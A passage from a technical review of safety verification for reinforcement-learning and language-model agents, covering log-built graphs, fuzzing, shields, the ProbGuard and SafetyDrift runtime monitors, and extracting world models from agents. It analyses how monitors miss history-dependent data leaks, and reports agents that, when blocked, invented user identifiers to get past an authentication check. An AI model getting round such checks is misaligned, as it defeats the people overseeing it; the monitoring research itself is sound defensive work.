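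Merging states adds another error. *xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) combined CAPS with a risk critic on the same navigation tasks and set each node's risk to the average over its states. If nine states have a risk of 0.05 and a tenth has 0.9, the average is only 0.135. For an ordinary agent in Navigation2, the graph's risk estimates had a normalized error of 44.5%, and the graph predicted the agent's action correctly 63.4% of the time.

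### Counterexamples that no real run follows

A violation in the graph is not certain proof that the agent is unsafe, although the hybrid method treats it as such. In an invented example, a robot shuttles between a depot and a corridor that ends in a wall. The clustering merges all the corridor states, whatever the robot's speed, so the graph has three nodes. The log contains 80 round trips in which the robot entered the corridor slowly and returned, and 20 short tests in which a technician started the robot in the corridor at full speed and it hit the wall.

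| From | To | Logged steps | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | Corridor | 80 | 1 |
| Corridor | Depot | 80 | 0.8 |
| Corridor | Wall | 20 | 0.2 |

Let x be the probability of eventually hitting the wall from the corridor. Then x = 0.2 + 0.8x, so x = 1. Storm computes that a robot starting at the depot is certain to crash, and the path depot–corridor–wall is a counterexample. But a robot that always enters the corridor slowly never crashes. Both steps on the path occur in the log, but never in the same run.

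In *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000) call such a counterexample "spurious" and use it to improve the abstract model. Here, splitting the corridor into a slow node and a fast one removes the false alarm. The fast node still leads to the wall, but no logged step leads from the depot to the fast node.

To check whether an alarm is false, an engineer has to replay it. Vinzent and colleagues could use a solver to check whether the real policy and environment can follow a route, but that requires known transitions. With only a log, the engineer must run the agent from a normal starting state. If the graph gives a 0.2 probability of a crash on each trip and 50 trips produce none, that figure is almost certainly wrong, because if it were correct, only about one in 70,000 sets of 50 trips would be free of crashes.

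One replayed crash proves that the agent can crash. To prove that the agent violates a requirement that allows 5% of runs to fail, the engineer also has to estimate how often runs fail.

If the technician's tests are missing from the log, the graph has no edge to the wall, and Storm finds no possible collision, even though the real robot may occasionally enter too fast and crash. *StructRL* (2026), which builds graphs from an agent's stored experience, distinguishes the same two problems: merged states with different successors, and transitions that nobody has observed. It warns that unobserved transitions may still be possible.

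Unlike a sound over-approximation, a graph counted from a log can therefore both raise false alarms and miss real dangers.

### Searching beyond the log

The developers accept that a pass does not prove safety. When Storm finds no violation, their software searches for failures in a simulator:

1. It ranks the logged states by estimated risk and starts runs from the riskiest ones.
2. Before each action, it measures how unfamiliar the state and action are. Five networks each convert the pair into a list of numbers, and the largest distance between any two lists is the uncertainty. The networks should agree on familiar cases and disagree on unfamiliar ones.
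3. If the uncertainty is low, the software alters the state and measures again, up to a fixed number of times. It moves the state toward regions where the agent's value estimate differs most from the reward plus the estimated value of the next state.
4. If the risk critic's score exceeds a threshold, the software records a violation and ends the run. Otherwise the agent acts, and the process repeats from step 2.

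A recorded violation is therefore a high risk score, not an observed accident. The software checks the score before the agent acts, so a risky starting state can count as a violation by itself. The altered state may also be one the agent could never reach, such as a combination of glucose and insulin that no patient could have. An engineer can continue the run to see whether an accident follows, and check whether the agent can reach that state from a normal start.

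The same critic labels the nodes, determines what counts as a violation, and guides the choice of starting states. If it has never learned that an obstacle is dangerous, all three steps can miss that obstacle.

### Results on the three tasks

In Navigation2 and Maze, an agent moves through a continuous space to a goal and must avoid obstacles or walls. In the insulin task, an agent chooses one of 21 doses every ten minutes for a simulated day and tries to keep a diabetic patient's glucose between 65 and 105 mg/dL. All three agents learned with soft actor-critic.

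The developers built one set of graphs with CAPS and another with k-means, a standard clustering method that assigns each point to the nearest of a fixed number of centers:

| Task | Nodes matching the agent's action, CAPS / k-means | Violations found by Storm, CAPS / k-means |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation2 | 83% / 60% | 5–11 / 2 |
| Maze | 51% / 36% | 5–11 / 0 |
| Insulin | 37% / 25% | 5–11 / 0 |

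They conclude that k-means misses violations because its graphs match the agent's behavior less well. That is plausible, but the violation counts can't show it, because the counterexamples weren't replayed and some of the extra violations in the CAPS graphs may be spurious. The insulin graph is the least trustworthy because its nodes match the agent's action only 37% of the time (although a neighboring dose may have nearly the same effect) and because insulin acts with a delay. Two patients can have the same glucose reading while one's glucose is rising and the other's is falling because of earlier doses, and a node that merges them loses this difference.

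The developers also ran the search on every task, even though Storm had already found violations. Limited to 100 episodes, the search found 94 violations in Maze and 86 in Navigation2. In both tasks it found more than a search guided only by uncertainty and more than DRLFuzz, a risk-guided fuzzer (a program that repeatedly alters inputs to provoke failures). In the insulin task, DRLFuzz found the most, with 100. These numbers are a poor guide to how often the agents fail in normal use, because the search deliberately starts from risky states.

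To measure diversity, the developers computed the average distance between the violating runs that each method found:

| Task | Hybrid method's search | DRLFuzz | Uncertainty-based search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin | 71.54 | 34.96 | 27.82 |
| Navigation2 | 5.23 | 11.36 | – |
| Maze | 0.15 | 0.30 | – |

The hybrid method's search found more varied failures than DRLFuzz in the insulin task, but DRLFuzz found more varied ones in the two navigation tasks. The hybrid method's insulin failures were also much further from the logged data, at an average distance of more than 49, compared with 5.8 for DRLFuzz. When the search could alter each state up to 20 times, the distance rose to 534. The developers interpret these large distances as success in finding new kinds of failure. They could equally mean that the search had left the range of realistic patients, which a clinician would have to judge.

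The search found its first violation in its first run on every task. DRLFuzz needed one or two runs but was the fastest method overall, taking 2.5 seconds in Navigation2.

How much the guidance contributes is unclear. Allowing 1, 10 or 20 alterations made little difference in the navigation tasks, so most of the benefit there may come from the choice of starting states. Running the unaltered agent from the same states would test this. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2024) ran a similar test on another fuzzer, whose guidance favors sequences of states unlike those already seen. In most cases, the fuzzer found more faults without that guidance. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) reports that published results are hard to compare because their settings, baselines and metrics differ, so it tests five fuzzers and random testing under the same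 conditions.

### Passing the check with a fallback policy

The developers also built a shield that replaces the agent's action with one from a fallback policy whenever the critic's score is too high. To train the fallback policy, they first train an adversary to seek out danger, then train the fallback to act as differently from it as possible. But acting differently is not always safe. For example, if the adversary steers into the left wall, a fallback that steers into the right wall acts very differently and also crashes.

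| Task | Violations found by Storm with the shield | Violations found by the search, without / with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0 | 94 / 63 |
| Navigation2 | 0 | 86 / 57 |

The search recorded about a third fewer violations with the shield, but it still recorded dozens for agents that had passed verification in Storm. The developers take these violations as evidence that every agent that passes must also be searched, which holds as long as some of the violations are real. The reduction is weaker evidence that the shield prevents accidents, because the same critic both triggers the shield and scores the result.

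Shefin and colleagues provide more independent evidence for this kind of fallback policy. They forced agents in Navigation2 to take harmful actions in risky states and measured the proportion of each episode that the agents spent acting safely. An unprotected agent did worst on this measure, and the agent with this kind of fallback did best.

The developers left the shield out of the insulin experiments because harm there builds up over several doses, which makes it hard to train a shield that intervenes in time. They name this as a limitation, along with the fact that CAPS can't yet process images.

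### A PAC guarantee without a sample size

The developers also state a PAC guarantee: the probability that Storm and the search together miss an existing violation is at most δ. The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

- **Coverage.** Every unsafe run either appears in the graph or begins in a node labeled high-risk.
- **Accurate risk scores.** The critic's error is at most ε for every state and action.
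- **Recognition of unfamiliar cases.** The five networks assign high uncertainty to anything unlike the log, except with probability δ.

No finite log can guarantee that the first assumption holds, because the graph contains only the steps someone recorded. Without the technician's tests, the graph in the corridor example has no edge to the wall, and the depot looks safe even though the unsafe run begins there.

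The second assumption is also demanding, because it covers states that appear in neither the log nor the search. Even if it holds, the search can miss a violation near the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 and an error of up to 0.1, the critic may score a state at 0.45 when its true risk is 0.55, and the search will not record the violation.

The proof also assumes that the search will explore any region with high uncertainty. But the search starts from logged states and runs for 100 episodes, so it may never reach such a region. Neither the number of episodes nor the size of the log appears in the guarantee, so increasing them does not change δ. In an ordinary PAC guarantee, such as those for counted Markov chains in the next section, more data reduce the error or the chance of exceeding it. Here δ is the assumed failure rate of the uncertainty estimate, and an engineer would have to measure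 that rate on dangerous situations missing from the log.

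## Self-driving software and language-model agents: a Markov chain learned from traces

Clustering software defined the nodes in the graphs built from navigation logs, so a single node could contain both safe and unsafe states. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) also counts transitions in recorded runs (traces), but an engineer defines the states first. The counts give a Markov chain of the agent and its surroundings together. While the agent works, a monitor uses the chain to estimate the probability that the run will stay safe, and it intervenes if the estimate drops too low.

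The monitor needs only the sequence of states that the agent passes through, so how the agent was trained or chooses its actions makes no difference. The two test subjects are Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving platform, which combines neural networks with hand-written control logic, and a simulated household agent whose decisions come from OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini. Neither is a model-free agent of the kind discussed so far. The method therefore extends the counting approach beyond reinforcement learning, but it would work in the same way for an agent trained with Q-learning. It first appeared in August 2025 under the name Pro2Guard, and the ASE software engineering conference published it in 2026.

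### Three questions about a stove

Suppose a household agent must not stay out of the kitchen for ten minutes or more while the stove is on. An engineer turns this rule into three yes-or-no questions, or predicates: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for at least ten minutes. The three answers form the abstract state. There are at most 2³ = 8 abstract states, and some are impossible, such as being in the kitchen while also having been away for ten minutes. This technique is called predicate abstraction. Because the rule is built from the predicates, the situations that share an abstract state are either all safe or all unsafe.

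The software then converts each trace to abstract states and counts the transitions. In the published example, 184 transitions start with the agent in the kitchen and the stove off, and 31 of them lead to the stove being on. The estimated probability is 31/184, or 16.85%.

So that a transition missing from the traces does not get probability 0, the software adds one to the count of every transition that the engineer considers possible, a correction known as Laplace smoothing:

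P(s′ | s) = ( n(s, s′) + 1 ) / ( n(s) + k )

Here n(s, s′) is the number of transitions from s to s′, n(s) is the total number of transitions out of s, and k is the number of possible next states. With k = 3, the estimate for turning on the stove becomes 32/187, or 17.1%, and a possible transition that never occurred gets 1/187, or 0.5%. Transitions that the engineer rules out, such as a crashed car reaching its destination, keep probability 0.

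The extra counts have a large effect when data are scarce. If the agent has left a state only six times and there are four possible next states, an unseen transition gets a probability of 1/10. If that transition leads to an unsafe state, the monitor computes a risk of at least 10% although no accident has happened there.

### The threshold for intervening

At each step, the monitor determines the current abstract state and looks up the answer to this query:

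`P=? [ G !"unsafe" ]`

G stands for "always", so the answer is the probability that the agent never enters an unsafe state from here on. The monitor intervenes if this probability is below a threshold θ, so a higher θ makes the monitor stricter. In one example, the agent plans to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The probability of staying safe is 0.86 and θ is 0.9, so the monitor intervenes.

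The monitor can then halt the agent or add a warning to its prompt that gives the rule, the current state, and the dangerous transition with its probability. After a warning, the agent plans again and may turn off the stove before leaving. A single calculation in PRISM takes about 430 milliseconds, but the chain stays fixed during a run, so the software can calculate the result for every state in advance. With the results for 32 states computed in advance, the monitor needs less than 50 milliseconds per decision.

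### Halting and re-prompting the household agent

Wang and colleagues tested the household agent on tasks from SafeAgentBench, a collection of simulated chores with safety rules. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates:

| Intervention | θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Drop in unsafe runs | Drop in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% | – | – |
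| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 28% | 18% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 47% | 31% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 87% | 66% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 94% | 82% |
| Re-prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 65% | 20% |

At the strictest setting, halting prevents 94% of unsafe runs but also 82% of task completions. This is only a little better than halting runs at random, which would reduce both by the same proportion. Re-prompting at the same threshold gives a much better balance between safety and task completion, since a false alarm does little harm if the agent can read the warning and carry on.

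### Warning times on the road

Traffic laws often include a deadline. At a yellow light with a stop line ahead, for example, the car must stop within 100 control cycles, or ten seconds. Whether it breaks this law depends on how long ago the light changed, which you can't tell from the car's current speed and position, so the software adds a countdown to the state. If the countdown runs out before the car stops, the system enters a "violation" state. The query is the probability that the system never enters that state.

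Wang and colleagues measured how many seconds before each violation the estimate first fell below θ. They also ran the monitor on safe drives to count false alarms:

| Scenario | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Yellow light | 15.84 s | 15.84 s | 15.84 s |
| 2. Red light | 13.41 s | 13.41 s | 13.41 s |
| 3. Collision | 0.34 s | 1.76 s | 23.87 s |
| 4. Red light | 0.01 s | 0.01 s | 15.15 s |
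| 5. Red light | 6.22 s | 9.33 s | 21.06 s |
| 6. Collision | 12.57 s | 23.02 s | 38.66 s |
| 7. Traffic jam | 0.77 s | 0.77 s | 0.77 s |
| False alarms on safe drives | 0% | 75% | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, comes at a threshold where every safe drive also sets off the alarm. A monitor that raised the alarm at the start of every drive would warn even earlier. The results at θ = 0.3 are more informative. Four of the seven warnings come at least six seconds ahead, which is enough time to brake. The other three come less than a second ahead, and one of them, at 0.01 seconds, is useless because the calculation alone takes about 0.1 seconds.

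An earlier monitor, REDriver, measures how far the car's speed, distance and other variables are from breaking a rule. At its strictest setting, it warned earlier than ProbGuard at θ = 0.3 in three scenarios and later in two. Wang and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for REDriver, so it is hard to say which monitor is better.

### How many traces a guarantee needs

Wang and colleagues learned each chain from 30 traces. To find how many traces a formal guarantee would require, they used two results from *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains* (Bazille, Genest and colleagues, 2020).

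The weaker result covers only the probability of failing before the system returns to its starting state, and it uses plain counts without smoothing. Bazille and colleagues prove that in a chain built from these counts, this probability equals the share of recorded runs that failed, so the chain needs no more data than an estimate from simulated runs. An error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence requires up to 185 runs in the simplest case, and Wang and colleagues give a range of 185 to 1,016 for driving. By the same formula, 30 runs give a margin of about 0.25, which is too wide to distinguish a probability of 0.86 from a threshold of 0.9. The result also applies to runs from a fixed start, whereas the monitor relies on estimates from the middle of a run.

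The stronger result covers every starting state and every property in computation tree logic (CTL), the language from which PCTL developed. It needs far more data because small errors in the transition probabilities can cause large errors in the final probability. Suppose that at each step a car crashes with probability 0.00001, arrives safely with probability 0.00001, and otherwise stays in its current abstract state. It eventually crashes with probability 0.5. If a learned chain has 0.000005 for the crash and 0.000015 for the arrival, each is wrong by only 0.000005, but the calculated probability of an eventual crash falls to 0.25.

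Bazille and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a conditioning number, B. Take all the states from which the outcome is still open, and let c be the lowest probability, from any of them, that the outcome is settled within ℓ steps. B is the largest value of ℓ/c over all the sets of states that a property might ask about. In the car example, the outcome is settled at each step with probability 0.00002, so B is 1/0.00002 = 50,000. The condition for the guarantee is

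visits to each state ≥ (1.1 × B)² × H

where H is the number of visits needed to estimate that state's transitions to within 0.1. The square appears because the transitions have to be B times as precise, and B times the precision takes B² times the data.

Household tasks move forward from picking something up to putting it down, so their outcomes are settled quickly. Wang and colleagues measured conditioning numbers between 1 and 481 and report that certification would take between 530 and about 100,000 traces. The upper figure looks too low, because with B = 481 the squared factor is about 280,000 and H is at least 46 for any state with more than one outcome, so each such state would need about 13 million visits.

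For driving, B is between 10 million and 100 million. Apollo's software records a state ten times a second, so the car's abstract state stays the same from one record to the next with probability above 99.9%, and transitions to other states have probabilities below 0.00001. Squaring B multiplies the requirement by more than a hundred trillion. Wang and colleagues therefore used plain counts for driving and accepted the weaker guarantee, so transitions missing from the traces again have probability 0.

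The stronger guarantee also requires the engineer's list of possible transitions to be exactly right. Omitting a transition can hide a danger, and including an impossible one can make a safe system appear dangerous. Suppose an agent waits in a safe state that it can never leave, but the list wrongly includes a transition from that state to an accident. Smoothing gives this transition a small probability, and because the query has no time limit, the computed probability of an accident is 1.

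The theory works well when its conditions hold. Bazille and colleagues repeated the learning 1,000 times on each of two small systems. The estimated failure probability was within 0.1 of the true value in 999 runs on one system and 995 on the other, compared with the 950 guaranteed. But both systems were built as Markov chains, and an agent described by a few predicates may not behave as one.

### A failure that depends on history

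A learned chain assumes the Markov property, which fails if the states leave out relevant history. Suppose an office agent reads a file, writes a summary, and emails it to a client. In 20 of 100 traces the file is confidential and the email leaks its contents, and in the other 80 the file is public. If the engineer uses a single state for "writing the summary", the chain gives a 0.2 probability of a leak from that state. The true probability is 1 if the agent has read a confidential file and 0 if it has not.

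No threshold separates the leaks from the harmless runs. With θ = 0.7, the monitor allows every leak, because the estimated probability of staying safe is 0.8. With θ = 0.9, it stops every run, including the 80 harmless ones. The chain's estimate of the probability of a leak over a whole run, 0.2, is correct, so a check from the starting state would not detect the problem.

More data would not help, since a million traces in the same proportions would give 0.2 again. A PAC bound limits the difference between the learned chain and a true chain over the same abstract states. No such true chain exists here, because what happens after "writing the summary" depends on an earlier state. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds do not cover a badly chosen abstraction. Adding a predicate for whether the agent has read confidential data would fix the problem, but the engineer has to realize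 that this information matters.

Engineers can test for some of these failures. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents software that fits a second chain, in which the next state depends on both the current state and the one before it. The software selects this chain if the improvement in predicting the traces justifies the extra parameters. It would do so in the office example, because "confidential file, then writing" always leads to a leak. But if writing took several steps, the previous state would usually be "writing" too, and the test could miss the connection.

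The software also fits a chain to half of the traces and compares its predictions with the other half. In seven controlled simulations, the predicted probability of success within a given number of steps was off by at most 0.053. Tests on raw traces from standard agent benchmarks have not yet been done. Wang and colleagues name the Markov assumption as a main threat to their results but report no test of it.

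### Data leaks in SafetyDrift

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) studies this kind of leak, in which every step looks harmless by itself. Each state records the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules sort the 60 possible combinations into five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. An agent that has read passwords can never return to "safe".

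They ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, on 40 simulated office and technical tasks and collected 357 traces. From 285 of these, they estimated the transition probabilities between the five levels. An agent at "mild", for example, stays there with probability 0.74, moves to "elevated" with probability 0.13, and commits a violation with probability 0.13. From "elevated", the probability of a violation in the next step is 0.07. The probability of a violation within two steps of "mild" is therefore

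0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 ≈ 0.235

To calculate the risk of a violation within h steps, the software raises the matrix of transition probabilities to the power h. Starting from "mild", the risk within five steps is 46.3%. The risk over unlimited time has a closed formula. If Q is the matrix of transition probabilities among the four levels before a violation, and I is the identity matrix, then (I − Q)⁻¹ gives the expected number of visits to each level. Multiplying each number by that level's one-step probability of a violation and adding the results gives the eventual risk.

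Dhodapkar and Pishori present the closed formula as an advantage over ProbGuard because their check takes less than 0.001 milliseconds, compared with 5 to 28 milliseconds for ProbGuard's. But the mathematics is the same as in PRISM, and both monitors look up stored values, so the speed difference comes from the implementation.

By this formula, the eventual risk is 1 from every level. Dhodapkar and Pishori conclude that every agent will violate safety if left unsupervised for long enough. But their chain has no state for finishing a task, so a run can end only in a violation. They note themselves that real agents finish and stop, and in two of the four task categories hardly any runs contained a violation:

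| Task category | Runs | Runs with a violation | Predicted risk within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 85% from "mild", 97% from "elevated" |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 56–67% |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | below 5% |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | below 5% |

The monitor uses a separate chain for each category. On 72 test traces, it detected 94.7% of the violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, with false alarms on 11.8% of the safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6%, with a false-alarm rate of 38.2%.

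The task category alone could explain these results. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task before it began would have caught 180 of the 186 violating runs in the full dataset (96.8%) and flagged 20 of the 171 safe ones (11.7%). The chain may help decide when to intervene in a run, but these figures give no evidence that it helps decide which runs need it. The violation labels are also uncertain because they depend on which tools the agent used. An email counts as a leak even if the agent removed all the confidential details before sending it.

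Unlike Wang and colleagues, Dhodapkar and Pishori tested the Markov assumption statistically, and the test rejected it. Their chain predicted the next level correctly 75.3% of the time, compared with 81.6% for a chain that also used the previous level and 83.6% for one that used the previous two. They kept the simplest chain because adding one step of memory to the monitor did not change its detection or false-alarm rates. One would expect this if the category determines most of the alarms.

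A chain learned from one language model may partly carry over to another. In 19 runs with the smaller Claude Haiku, the probability of moving from "mild" to a violation was 11.6%, compared with 11.9% for Sonnet on the same tasks. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reports that a single state machine fitted the traces of four language models on a customer-service benchmark, and concludes that the tools, tasks and prompts shape an agent's behavior more than the model does. But a state machine records only which steps can follow one another, and estimating risk also requires the probability of each step.

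### Strength of the evidence

*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), covers 38 studies, of which only ProbGuard has a probabilistic model. SafetyDrift is not among the 38. The review also mentions AgentGuard, which is outside that set and learns an MDP of an agent's behavior while the agent runs.

The review gives the evidence for ProbGuard's early warnings its lowest rating, "Very Low", because it comes from a single study in two narrow domains. This rating means that larger studies would probably find substantially different figures. Under ProbGuard, the re-prompted agent completed 47.74% of its tasks, which is 80.4% of the unmonitored agent's rate. The review incorrectly reports the 80.4% as the task completion rate.

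Dantas and colleagues also describe an experiment with customer-service agents in which a safety system blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. When the system blocked one approach, the agents tried others, for example by inventing user identifiers to get past an authentication check. A chain learned from unmonitored runs would contain few of these workarounds, so its estimates could be wrong once a monitor intervenes.

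## Reading transition probabilities out of the agent's own choices

The transition models so far came from experts, simulators, equations or recorded runs. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that a sufficiently capable agent can also be a source. If the agent can reach many goals that take several steps, one can approximate the transition probabilities from its choices without looking inside its network.

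The theorem covers agents that receive a goal as an input and always choose the same action for the same goal and history. Each goal is a formula in linear temporal logic, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher". The environment has finitely many fully observable states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

### Betting on a door

Suppose a robot can push a stiff door, which opens with an unknown probability P. An engineer gives the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways:

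- Turn left first, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times.
- Turn right first, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times.

The robot can take as long as it likes to return to the closed door between pushes. It can't influence P, so its only real decision is which bet to pursue, and its first turn reveals that decision. The engineer asks again with different values of k. If P is 0.3, the bets have these chances:

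| k | Opens at most k times | Opens more than k times | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Right |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Left |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

The best first move switches at k = 3, so the engineer estimates P as 3/10. The robot never has to push the door, because the engineer only needs to query the policy for its first action. A binary search finds the switch in about six queries for bets on 50 pushes. Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives the whole transition function.

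### The error bound

The accuracy depends on the goal depth n and the failure rate δ. The goal depth is the number of subgoals the agent must complete in order. Each push needs two subgoals (reach the door and push it, then get the required outcome) and the first turn adds one, so a bet on N pushes has depth 2N + 1. The failure rate measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible policy. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest achievable. If the best policy succeeds half the time and δ is 0.2, the agent must succeed at least 40% of the time.

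An imperfect robot can choose the worse bet when the two are close. With δ = 0.4, it may turn left at k = 2, because 0.38 is more than 60% of 0.62, and the estimate is then 0.2. It can't turn left at k = 1, where the gap is too wide. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is always limited:

| estimate − P | ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof uses the fact that the number of openings has mean NP and standard deviation √(NP(1 − P)). At the switch, neither bet can be much worse than the other, so k can't be far into either tail of this distribution. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability lies far from a mean, then implies that k is within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of NP. For an optimal agent, the bound equals the standard error from watching N real pushes.

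Even a poor agent's choices can reveal transition probabilities accurately if its goals are deep enough. An agent with δ = 0.99 and goals of depth 10,001 has the same error bound as an optimal agent with goals of depth 101.

### Rare transitions come out as zero

For n = 101, which means 50 attempts, and δ = 0, the bound and the estimate from an optimal agent are:

| True probability P | Bound on the error | Bound relative to P | Estimate |
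|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.071 | 14% | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.042 | 42% | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 141% | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.0045 | 447% | 0 |

The bound shrinks as P falls, but much more slowly, so at P = 0.001 it is more than four times P. The actual estimate there is 0, as it is for every probability below about 1.4%, because "no successes in 50 attempts" is the better bet.

A model checker would then compute a risk of 0, even for an accident that happens on 1% of steps, just as it would if a fall were missing from recorded data. To get an estimate above 0 for a transition with probability 0.001, the agent would have to bet correctly on 693 attempts, which is a goal depth of 1,387. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with imperfect skill or limited depth may not have learned its environment's rare transitions.

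They still suggest using extracted models for safety, because the models get more accurate as agents become more capable. This argument is good for common transitions, although under Lobel and Parr's limit an error of 0.07 per step could still grow to 0.52 after ten steps. The argument is weak for rare accidents, because an agent can be very capable on goals of depth 101 and still reveal nothing about such accidents.

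### Agents that look only one step ahead

The second theorem concerns agents that are optimal only for immediate outcomes, such as "the light is on in the next step". Their choices do not constrain any transition probability.

Suppose two buttons each turn on a light with the same probability p. Neither button is better than the other for the goal "light on" or the goal "light off", so any choice is optimal whether p is 0.01 or 0.99. In other environments, we can infer from the agent's choices that one action is at least as likely as another to produce some outcome. But any pattern of choices is also consistent with all actions being equally likely to produce it, so each probability could still be anything from 0 to 1.

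The bets on the door avoid this problem because the agent only announces a choice on the first turn, and both options then depend on the same transition. With an immediate goal, the agent's first action is the attempt to reach it, so the engineer can compare actions but can't measure the transition probability for any of them.

### An experiment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the extraction in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, each with at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, ten agents for each amount. These are the average errors in the recovered probabilities:

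| Training steps | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The extraction still worked fairly well, which suggests that good average performance can be enough.

However, these agents were model-based, although the extraction procedure saw only their choices. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model known to be there, but not that a model-free agent has one. Deeper goals stop helping because they only bring the procedure closer to the agent's own estimates, which are rough after 500 steps, when the agent has seen each of the 100 state-action pairs five times on average.

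### Recovering transitions from Q-values

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, did test model-free agents. Their method, P-learning, uses the agent's Q-values instead of its choices. Suppose an agent has learned Q-values for several rewards, which they call goals. For each goal g, accurate Q-values satisfy

Q_g(s, a) = Σₛ′ Tr(s, a, s′) × ( r_g(s′) + γV_g(s′) )

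where r_g(s′) is the reward for landing in s′ and V_g(s′) is the value of continuing from there. Q-learning uses samples of the environment to find Q. P-learning takes Q and the rewards as given and adjusts a guess at Tr until the equations hold as closely as possible. Each goal adds one equation for every state and action.

At the ledge, where two environments gave the same Q-values, the value of 8 and the fact that probabilities add up to 1 give only two equations for three unknowns. A second reward, 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise, would supply the third equation, because its value is the probability of a fall, which is 0 in environment A and 0.1 in B. But the agent can learn that value only by falling sometimes, and an error of 0.005 in it becomes an equal error in the model, enough to hide a risk of 0.001.

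Letcher and colleagues prove how many reward functions are enough to determine Tr. If each action always has the same result and the number of states is finite, almost any single reward function is enough. If outcomes are random, there must in general be as many reward functions as states. With only one reward function, for any number of states from four upward, there are environments where even knowing every policy's Q-values at every discount factor is not enough to determine Tr.

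In Reacher, where a two-jointed arm must touch a target, training agents on only four target positions was enough to extract an accurate model. The agents' Q-values were poor, with a normalized squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside that model were close to optimal at new tasks, including reaching a given speed of rotation.

In MountainCar, one agent trained on target positions and another on target velocities. Their extracted transition models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the real dynamics. Two agents can therefore agree closely and still share an error, so comparing their models cannot replace comparing either one with the environment.

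Reacher and MountainCar have deterministic transitions. Letcher and colleagues tested random transitions in a small grid of four rooms, where 20 goals were enough even when the agent could be teleported. They have not tested the method on very large finite environments, and it does not cover agents that learn no Q-values.

### A plan inside a Sokoban network

Extracting a model from an agent's choices or Q-values shows that they contain enough information to reconstruct the transitions, but not that the network represents those transitions or uses them to decide. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that people use "world model" for many things, from learned simulators to policies that contain a model only implicitly.

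In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a model-free agent trained on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They used simple classifiers called probes to read from the network's internal activations where the agent was going to move and push the boxes. When they altered those activations, the agent's behavior changed accordingly. This is evidence that the agent forms a plan and acts on it, which observing its choices alone could not establish.

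A plan covers only the moves the agent intends to make, while the transition function a model checker needs also covers the outcomes of anything else that might happen. Sokoban is also deterministic, so the network has no probabilities to represent. Letcher and colleagues count the study as evidence of implicit forward models, but note that it does not address how to extract one or whether it would be unique.

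If an agent represents its environment well but plans badly, its choices won't show knowledge that a probe could find. But a probe has to be trained, so it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the agent or in the probe.

### Agents without goals and accidents without return

An engineer can't offer bets to most agents in the earlier case studies. The flag-collecting robot and the Atari agents each learned from one reward and have no input for a goal. Some newer agents accept arbitrary formulas in linear temporal logic, and Richens and colleagues propose extracting models from such agents to debug them. The proof requires competence at only a small family of goals, but these are long, artificial bets that an agent would rarely encounter in ordinary training.

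The assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other is a more serious problem for safety. A robot that breaks when it falls off a ledge cannot go back for another attempt. Suppose the engineer offers it a choice between "no falls in 50 attempts" and "at least one fall in 50 attempts". The second bet requires all 50 attempts, so the robot can win it only by surviving 49 and falling on the last. The first bet is better whenever P is below 0.5. The extraction would therefore give a probability of 0 for a fall that happens 40% of the time, even with a perfectly rational robot and however many attempts the bet includes. (Sokoban has such dead ends too, because the player can't pull a box back out of a corner.)

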